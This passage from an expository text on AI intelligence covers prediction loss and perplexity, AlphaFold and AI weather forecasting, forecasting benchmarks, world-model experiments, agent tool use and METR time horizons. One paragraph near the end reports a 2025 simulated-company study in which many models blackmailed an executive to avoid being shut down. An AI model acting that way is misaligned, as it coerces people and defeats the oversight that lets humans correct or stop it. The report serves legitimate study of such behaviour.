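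This property suits text, since predicting a passage amounts to answering a long chain of questions about what comes next. An LLM reads the text so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives 10 percent to "really" after "I", 50 percent to "like" after that, and 2 percent to "chocolate". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are about 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average is 2.30. This average is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N predicted tokens, it is

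L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens).

The first stage of an LLM's training, called pretraining, adjusts the weights to lower this loss over a huge collection of text. Even a perfect predictor couldn't bring the loss to zero, because nobody can tell from the words "I really like" whether the writer is about to mention chocolate or cheese. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, which is 10 here, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

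A low loss means a model predicts text well, which isn't the same as predicting the events the text describes. If most writers repeat a mistake, the mistake is the best guess at what a writer will say next. Still, a lot of text is hard to predict without working something out. For example, predicting the printed output of a computer program requires knowing what the program does.

Training after pretraining can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap was less than one percentage point before the further training and about seven points afterwards.

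### Protein shapes and the weather

Some of the best machine predictors work with data other than ordinary text. Determining how a protein's chain of amino acids folds can take months or years in a laboratory. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape by first comparing the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one of two touching positions has to be compensated by a change in the other. The network combines many such clues to predict the folded protein's coordinates, and it estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

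Every two years, researchers test prediction methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind has since released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

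AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues tested whether it and three similar systems had learned the physics of binding. They altered proteins on the computer so that the pocket where a molecule normally sits could no longer hold it. The systems often placed the molecule there anyway. The systems had apparently learned where such molecules sit in familiar proteins, but not enough about the physics that holds them there.

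Weather forecasting allows a comparison between learned prediction and prediction from the laws of physics. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) instead learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, given its state now and six hours ago. Each prediction is fed back in to extend the forecast to ten days, which takes less than a minute on a single specialized chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

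GraphCast's forecasts blur when the outcome is uncertain, because its developers trained it to minimize squared error. When a storm might go either north or south, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is an average of the two. DeepMind's GenCast (2024) instead generates many separate forecasts, each showing one possible outcome in sharp detail, and the share of them that contain a storm gives its probability. It beat the European Centre's set of forecasts on 97 percent of 1,320 targets. The Centre has run its own AI model alongside its physics model since February 2025. In that year's Atlantic hurricane season, according to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physics model.

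These systems could still fail on weather unlike anything in the records. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing all hurricanes of category 3 and above from the training data of an AI weather model. The model then forecast weaker storms in place of category 5 ones. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still predict them there to some extent, using what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. But it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, whereas the equations of a physics model apply equally to both.

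### Forecasting elections, wars and prices

Forecasting public events takes a wider range of knowledge, and until recently people were clearly better at it. The standard of comparison is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks both people and AI systems questions that nobody can yet answer, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 percent" to every question would score 0.25. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

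AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine their reasoning. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

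"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41 percent of the time. The values for xAI and DeepMind were around 0.15, so those systems could well be slightly worse. A bigger problem is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and those estimates become less reliable as time passes.

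Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects the crowd's estimate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems may be copying these prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, it did only as well as the market, and its explanation of one forecast described relying heavily on market information. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters. Consulting a market is sensible, but a system that only repeats the price adds nothing to the bettors' estimate.

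Copying is less likely to explain AI systems' results on ForecastBench's other questions, which the institute generates from data such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May 2026, before they did so on the market questions. But the data-based questions suit machines better, because many can be forecast well by looking up a long series of past figures and working out how often something happens.

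More recent evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares professional forecasters with AI programs called bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Combining forecasts matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and in the individual rankings four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

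Experienced forecasters have changed their minds as well. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers LLMs close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, having argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the published results of Metaculus' public tournament that August also show bots near the top. The best results come mostly from specialized systems built around LLMs. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

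The best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It is still unclear whether this is also true of less ordinary ones. Alexander's first example of these is the conditional forecast, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. Past frequencies help less here because the forecaster has to think through a situation that may never arise.

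### Whether prediction requires a world model

A world model is an internal representation from which a system can work out what would happen if things were different. Many researchers suspect that good prediction requires one. Others think a large collection of rules of thumb would be enough, so a system could predict accurately and still fail when circumstances change.

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the moves in each game, with no rules or description of the board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions.

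To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. Its success showed that the information was present, but the network might not have been using it, so the researchers altered the internal activity until the probe read a board with one disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have memorized. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the representation was simpler than it had first appeared. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white.

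Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can build and use a model of whatever produces the sequence. This doesn't mean that LLMs have accurate models of the world, which is far larger than an Othello board and which text describes much less completely. The board has only 64 squares, its state follows exactly from the list of moves, and 20 million training games cover it thoroughly.

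In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. One of the models gave valid directions nearly every time, but when the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, forcing detours, its success rate fell to 67 percent. The map they reconstructed from its directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. The model had learned enough to handle ordinary rides without learning the actual layout of the streets.

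In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues asked what a model learns from the motion of planets. They trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems, and it learned to predict positions almost perfectly, including in systems it had never seen. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force acting on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m and a star of mass M at a distance r is

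F = GmM/r²,

where G is a constant. If the network had already represented the orbits in terms of masses, distances and forces, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the rest right. Its forces were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they got a nonsensical one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

A network can predict orbits this well without Newton's law of gravitation because it can rely on the shape of the orbit instead. Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that a planet moves along an ellipse, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Someone who knows this can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and predict where it will be next month without knowing anything about force, as astronomers did for decades before Newton. This method would fail if a second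 star passed by, because the orbit would no longer be an ellipse.

The experiment therefore shows that a system can predict almost perfectly without finding the law behind the data. The network may still have had a model of the orbit's shape, which is a real regularity. What a network learns also depends partly on which shortcuts are available to it. In 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent Newtonian forces by changing how it was trained. Most importantly, they let it see only a planet's last few positions, so that it could no longer fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit.

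Vafa's group also found a possible reason why Othello-GPT's representation may be less complete than it looks. When they trained similar networks further on small new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. The difference between such boards doesn't matter yet for predicting the next legal move, and training on prediction rewards a system only for drawing distinctions that improve its predictions.

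A mathematical result suggests that systems that act can rely less on shortcuts. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, some of which take many steps. They prove that if the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would, an observer can work out the probability of each result of each action from the agent's choices. These probabilities are a world model in the sense that matters for planning.

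In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a certain lever opens a door 70 percent of the time. The agent has to choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times in 100 presses or having it open more than k times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the first move shows which goal the agent has chosen. A competent agent will bet on more than 20 openings when k is 20, and on at most 95 when k is 95. It must switch somewhere around 70, and the switching point gives an estimate of the probability. The error in this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of presses.

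The probabilities recovered this way describe what happens if the agent presses the lever, so they go beyond correlations and capture the effects of interventions, which the coffee data could not do. Richens and colleagues show that no such guarantee is possible for agents that care only about the immediate result of each action.

The result is narrower than its title may suggest. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and nothing hidden from the agent, and nobody has shown that any current LLM is competent enough across enough goals to meet its conditions. The proof also derives the world model from the agent's choices, so it doesn't show how the agent stores that model. A huge table listing the right move for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem, although no part of it would resemble the representation of the board that Li and colleagues found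 inside Othello-GPT.

So prediction doesn't always require a world model. A system can often predict well from a shallow regularity while conditions stay the same, but the altered protein pockets and closed streets show how it fails when conditions change. A system with a world model will keep predicting well over a wider range of conditions. Under the functional definition, predictive ability therefore comes in degrees, and a score on familiar cases can hide the differences.

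### Whether perplexity measures intelligence

If LLMs acquire their abilities by learning to predict text, then their prediction loss might measure how intelligent they are. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that most other techniques in AI development only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. The post gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text held back from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On Raschka's account of the measure, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent. These increases look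 small compared with the difference in ability between a clumsy chatbot and a system that solves open problems.

The decline has recently become much steeper. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own computer code, and some critics suspect that part of the change reflects a heavier emphasis on code in recent training.

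OpenAI wants to use perplexity to limit how fast AI advances. On November 30, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

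Perplexity doesn't work well as an IQ score because models with the same perplexity can differ enormously in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had nearly equal losses, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 is clearly more capable. It also notes that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare.

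Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress perplexity misses. Ivanov measured how well the pretrained versions of 19 reasoning models with public weights predicted new text, and compared this with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When models had equal perplexity, later ones scored about 6.9 points higher for each year between their releases. The best public models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would have continued even if perplexity had not improved, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether the text was code or ordinary web pages, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code. The result may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

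Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of limits would have to make up for them. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarizes the argument, a limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems, and they could use the time to find better ways of training models. Ivanov mentions that companies might also inflate their perplexity artificially. In an extreme case, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity as soon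 as a Z appears, but it could be brilliant otherwise.

Neither side disputes that better prediction has accompanied greater ability. They disagree about how well text prediction measures overall ability, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is good evidence that it is not an adequate measure alone. OpenAI notes in its post that reasoning step by step before answering greatly improves a model's results on hard problems but does not lower its perplexity.

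## Using tools and changing the environment

Until 1960, most scientists believed that only humans make tools. Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute, defended this view in a London speech in 1875. He granted that apes throw sticks and crack nuts with stones, but saw no evidence that they choose special shapes for special purposes, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever* (2026). In the autumn of 1960, Jane Goodall watched wild chimpanzees in Tanzania poke stems into a termite mound, pull them out covered in termites, and eat the insects. The chimpanzees also stripped leaves off twigs to make better tools. Washington State University's *Meeting the Chimps* names two of them, David Greybeard and Goliath. Louis Leakey, the paleoanthropologist who had hired Goodall, replied, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees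 as humans" (Jane Goodall Institute, *Leakey and Goodall*).

When machines meet a definition of intelligence, people face much the same choice. They can change the definition, change their view of what makes humans special, or conclude that the machines are human-like. Biologists mostly gave up the idea that tools set humans apart, and then needed a definition of tool use that didn't mention humans.

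### How biologists define tool use

*Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* (St. Amant and Horton, 2007) examines the standard definition, which Benjamin Beck published in 1980. Beck defines tool use as using a loose object outside the body to change the form, position or condition of something else, or of the animal itself, more efficiently. The animal must also hold or carry the object during or just before use, and orient it properly. A chimpanzee fishing for termites meets this definition, but a rat pressing a lever for food doesn't, because the lever is attached to the box.

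St. Amant and Horton think control over the object matters more than whether the object is loose. They imagine a bird that dangles a hook into a tube, catches the handle of a small bucket of food and lifts the bucket out. If the hook hangs from a string attached to the tube, the bird is no longer using a tool under Beck's definition, although it is doing the same thing. In 2011 Robert Shumaker and colleagues revised the definition to allow attached objects that the animal can manipulate, but the rat's lever still doesn't qualify.

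*Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) explains that tool use is a relation between a user, a tool and a target. A climber gripping a rock has no separate target, so the rock isn't a tool. A bird that builds a nest with its beak has a target but no tool, which shows that an animal can change its environment a great deal without tools.

Other tools change only what the user knows. Researchers once saw a gorilla test the depth of water with a stick before wading further. St. Amant and Horton add the control of information to their definition to cover such cases, so an object can be a tool if it carries information between the user and the environment. This matters for AI because an LLM that calls a calculator or a search engine usually changes only the information it has.

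Unlike an animal, which ends roughly at its skin, an AI system has no obvious boundary, so people have to choose one. A calculator that a language model uses is a tool if they mean only the model, but part of the system if they mean the whole product. Either choice is reasonable, but anyone who credits a model with a result should say how much of the system they mean.

Using a tool also takes less ability than choosing, making or inventing one. Some wasps, for example, use a pebble to pound the soil around their nests flat. Choosing means picking the most suitable of several available objects for a job. Making means changing an object to work better, as the chimpanzees did with their twigs. Inventing means finding a new tool, or a new use for an old one, without having seen anyone do it. Biologists long treated tool use as a sign of intelligence, but Dani and Ramsey report growing doubts,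 because many forms of it don't need sophisticated thinking. A wasp's use of a pebble is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, while invention and choosing well in unfamiliar situations are much stronger evidence.

### How an AI agent uses tools

An LLM on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with an ordinary computer program that treats some of this text as commands. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, outlines the resulting loop. For example, suppose an online shop charges some of its customers the wrong sales tax, and the owner asks an agent to fix this:

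1. The program puts the owner's request, which sets the goal, into a prompt. It adds a description of each available tool. Here the tools can search files, open them, edit them and run commands.
2. The model processes the prompt, which contains everything it can observe.
3. The model chooses a tool by generating text in an agreed format, such as a request to search the shop's code for the word "tax".
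4. The program recognizes the format and runs the search.
5. The program adds the result, a list of three files, to the prompt.
6. The model runs again on the longer prompt and chooses the next step, such as opening one of the files.

In later rounds, the agent might find an outdated tax rate, correct it, and run the shop's automated tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the prompt, and the model can try something else. When the model writes an ordinary reply instead of calling a tool, the program shows the reply to the owner and stops.

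Searching the code only gave the agent information, but correcting the rate changed its environment, because the next customer will pay the right tax. The agent could also make a tool, such as a short script that finds every customer who paid too much. Writing the script is closer to stripping a twig to make a tool than to picking up a stone and using it as it is.

Lin emphasizes that each run of the model is still next-token prediction, even though the whole system can make decisions and act on them. The model's weights don't change during the loop, so anything the agent learns exists only in the prompt and the files it saves. Lin also separates competence at a task from agency. Fixing the tax rate shows competence, whether or not the system wants anything. Lin also warns against inferring beliefs or desires from fluent text.

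Long tasks are hard for agents because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If a task takes 100 steps, each step has a 99 percent chance of success, and any mistake ruins the task, the agent will finish only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Raising the success rate of each step to 99.9 percent raises the chance of finishing to about 90 percent. Small improvements in reliability can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Real agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes, as when a failed test leads to another attempt.

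### When a tool call is worth its cost

An agent also has to decide whether to use a tool. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and using a calculator loses 1 for the time and money it takes. The best choice has the highest expected value, which is the average score the agent would get if it faced the same situation many times.

If the model is right 70 percent of the time from memory, answering from memory is worth

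0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 10 = 4.

With the calculator it is right 98 percent of the time, since it occasionally enters the wrong sum. Using the calculator is worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 − 1 = 8.6,

so the agent should make the call. On easier sums, the model might be right 97 percent of the time from memory. Answering from memory is then worth

0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 9.4,

and the call no longer pays, even though the calculator is still slightly more accurate.

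In general, let p be the model's accuracy from memory, q its accuracy with the tool, c the cost of the call, R the value of a right answer and W the cost of a wrong one. The call pays when

(q − p)(R + W) > c.

In the example, the calculator must raise accuracy by more than five percentage points to be worth using, so the agent should use it whenever its memory is less than 93 percent reliable. This threshold rises with the stakes. If a wrong answer loses 100 points, as it might when someone is calculating a drug dose, the calculator is slightly better even when memory is 97 percent reliable, because using it is worth 6.8 points and relying on memory is worth 6.7.

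Skill with tools depends partly on skill at prediction, because an agent needs a good estimate of its own accuracy to choose well. A model that thinks it is right 97 percent of the time, but is really right 70 percent of the time, will skip the calculator and average 4 points instead of 8.6. A model that is right 97 percent of the time from memory but underrates itself will use the calculator and average 8.6 instead of 9.4, a much smaller loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after further training, which would also make a model worse at choosing tools.

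The agent's estimate of its accuracy should also not depend on how convenient that estimate is. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies illustrates this with Aesop's fox, which fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the fox then turns down the same grapes when a rabbit offers to fetch them for next to nothing, either it wasted energy jumping for bad grapes or it is missing out on good ones. An agent would make a similar mistake if it trusted its memory more because calculator calls had become expensive.

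Agents don't usually work out these sums explicitly, but training can teach them to choose as if they did. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model, Toolformer, to decide when a tool would help. They had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, and kept only the calls whose results made the following words noticeably easier to predict. After training on these examples, Toolformer solved about 40 percent of one set of arithmetic word problems, up from less than 8 percent before the training.

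### What agents can do

Agents can now use ordinary desktop software about as reliably as people do, at least on short tasks. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, that the agent must complete using the same windows and menus as a person. People completed about 72 percent of them, and the best model at the time completed about 12 percent. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 72.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on an updated version of the test, and it has released stronger models since.

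For longer work, METR measures how much human effort the tasks would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in time taken by a human expert, at which the agent should succeed half the time. A simple version of the underlying curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. If b is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 92 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours. It might finish in minutes, or fail in minutes.

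Progress on this measure has been faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model's limits.

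METR published new measurements on November 20, using longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

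The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times are off by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

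A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for them as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

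Agents do much worse when success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

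One reason for this gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, as it can in programming and mathematics. Agents also rely on such checks while they work. An agent can see from a failed test that its last edit was wrong, but it gets no error message when it designs an experiment badly.

### Finding new uses for familiar objects

An agent could use tools well just by copying what people do with them. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested whether language models could also discover new uses for tools. They see the models less as intelligent agents than as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know. On this view, the models should be good at familiar uses of tools and worse at discovering new ones.

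The researchers gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models a series of problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one problem, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler most with a compass, but only the teapot would work, because its bottom can be traced. In a separate part of the experiment, participants chose the object that goes best with the usual tool, and there the ruler was the right answer. Guessing would score about 33 percent in either part.

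| | Finding the associated object (% correct) | Finding an object that works (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Every model did worse than the children at finding an object that works. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, did far worse than chance, which suggests that the association with the missing tool misled it. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

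Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Affordances* that GPT-4 scored closer to the children than the children did to the adults, yet nobody concludes that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training, and made them harder by including two associated objects instead of one. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose immediately, it scored about 12 percentage points below people. When it assessed each object first, it scored 85 percent, compared with about 86 percent for people.

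The best choice for carrying water without a glass was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5's explanations suggest that it recognized that the cap keeps water out but usually failed to see that it would also keep water in, and it chose correctly only 10 percent of the time. GPT-4o always chose the cap. Both models did very badly on cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They rejected the ruler because it isn't sharp, whereas 80 percent of people realized that a thin, hard edge would go through a cucumber.

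In a second experiment, Gjerde and colleagues replaced the names of the objects with pictures. GPT-4o still scored 83 percent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 75 to 47 percent. When the researchers increased the number of options from four to nine, GPT-4o scored 71 percent and people scored 79 percent. These results are good evidence that a language model can find new uses for objects, and that the weakness Yiu and colleagues found was not a permanent limit of learning from text.

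Picking from a short list is still much easier for models than working out a solution in detail. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,000 tasks in which a model must identify which part of an object would do the job and explain why. A key, for example, can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp enough to cut or pry. The ten models tested could often choose a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60 percent when they also had to identify the right part or property. They did especially badly on rare uses. Gains from model size soon levelled off, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models were worse at discovering new tools than Qwen3-32B, a small open model that is weaker at logical reasoning. Language models helped to build the database that defines the right answers, so some workable solutions may have been marked wrong. Even so, a drop this large suggests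 that models can often identify an object that would work without being able to work out how to use it.

In all three experiments, the models only described or selected objects, without trying them. A person who isn't sure whether a ruler will cut a cucumber can test it. Yiu and colleagues hold that innovation depends on interacting with the world, and they contrast language models with AI systems that learn from the results of their actions. Today's software agents do interact with their environment, since they can run a program, see that it fails and try something different. Tests of language models without tools may therefore underestimate what agents can invent in software, though they are better evidence about tasks with physical objects.

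### Whether intelligence requires goals of one's own

The agent in the online shop did nothing until the owner made a request, and the owner gave it its goal. Some people think such a system is merely an elaborate tool and that the intelligence belongs to its user.

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues answer this objection in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, which argues that present AI systems have general intelligence. They accept that LLMs don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. They also argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated only by radio.

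Commenters on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, criticized the reply. Will Conner, who claims no expertise on AI, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. Conner thinks Chen and colleagues mostly just assert the opposite. Conner adds that the alien example may show that something without a body can be intelligent, but not that it can be generally intelligent. Daniel Story notes that the commentary itself defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien doesn't qualify.

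These are good criticisms of the commentary's case for general intelligence, and Conner's point about the alien applies equally to the oracle. People decide what to do without instructions all the time, so a system that can't do this lacks part of the human range. But the criticisms don't refute the weaker claim that a system can be intelligent to some degree without having its own goals, and the functional definition needs only that claim.

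A better argument for the weaker claim than the oracle comes from Yudkowsky and Soares' distinction between skill at steering and the choice of destination, which applies equally when someone else has chosen the destination. An architect who designs a hospital because a city ordered one needs as much intelligence as an architect who does it out of personal ambition. The online shop's owner asked for the right tax, but the agent had to work out that this meant searching the code, correcting a rate and running the tests. Waiting for a request is also weak evidence about ability, because a developer could have a timer start the agent every morning without making it any more intelligent.

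Agents also sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed the executive by threatening to reveal the affair, although nobody had asked them to. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid a shutdown, so the experiment doesn't show that the models have lasting goals of their own.

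If an oracle that only answers questions can be intelligent, changing the environment is not necessary for intelligence. This is a problem for the three-part definition if it requires all three functions.

One response is that the oracle changes its environment because its answers change what people believe and do. Stephen Hawking, whom Chen and colleagues give as an example of intelligence with very limited movement, changed physics almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. But if every effect of an answer counts, then a thermometer changes its environment whenever someone reads it and puts on a coat. The third function has to involve choosing an action because of the result it will bring about, and an oracle that simply reports the truth doesn't do that.

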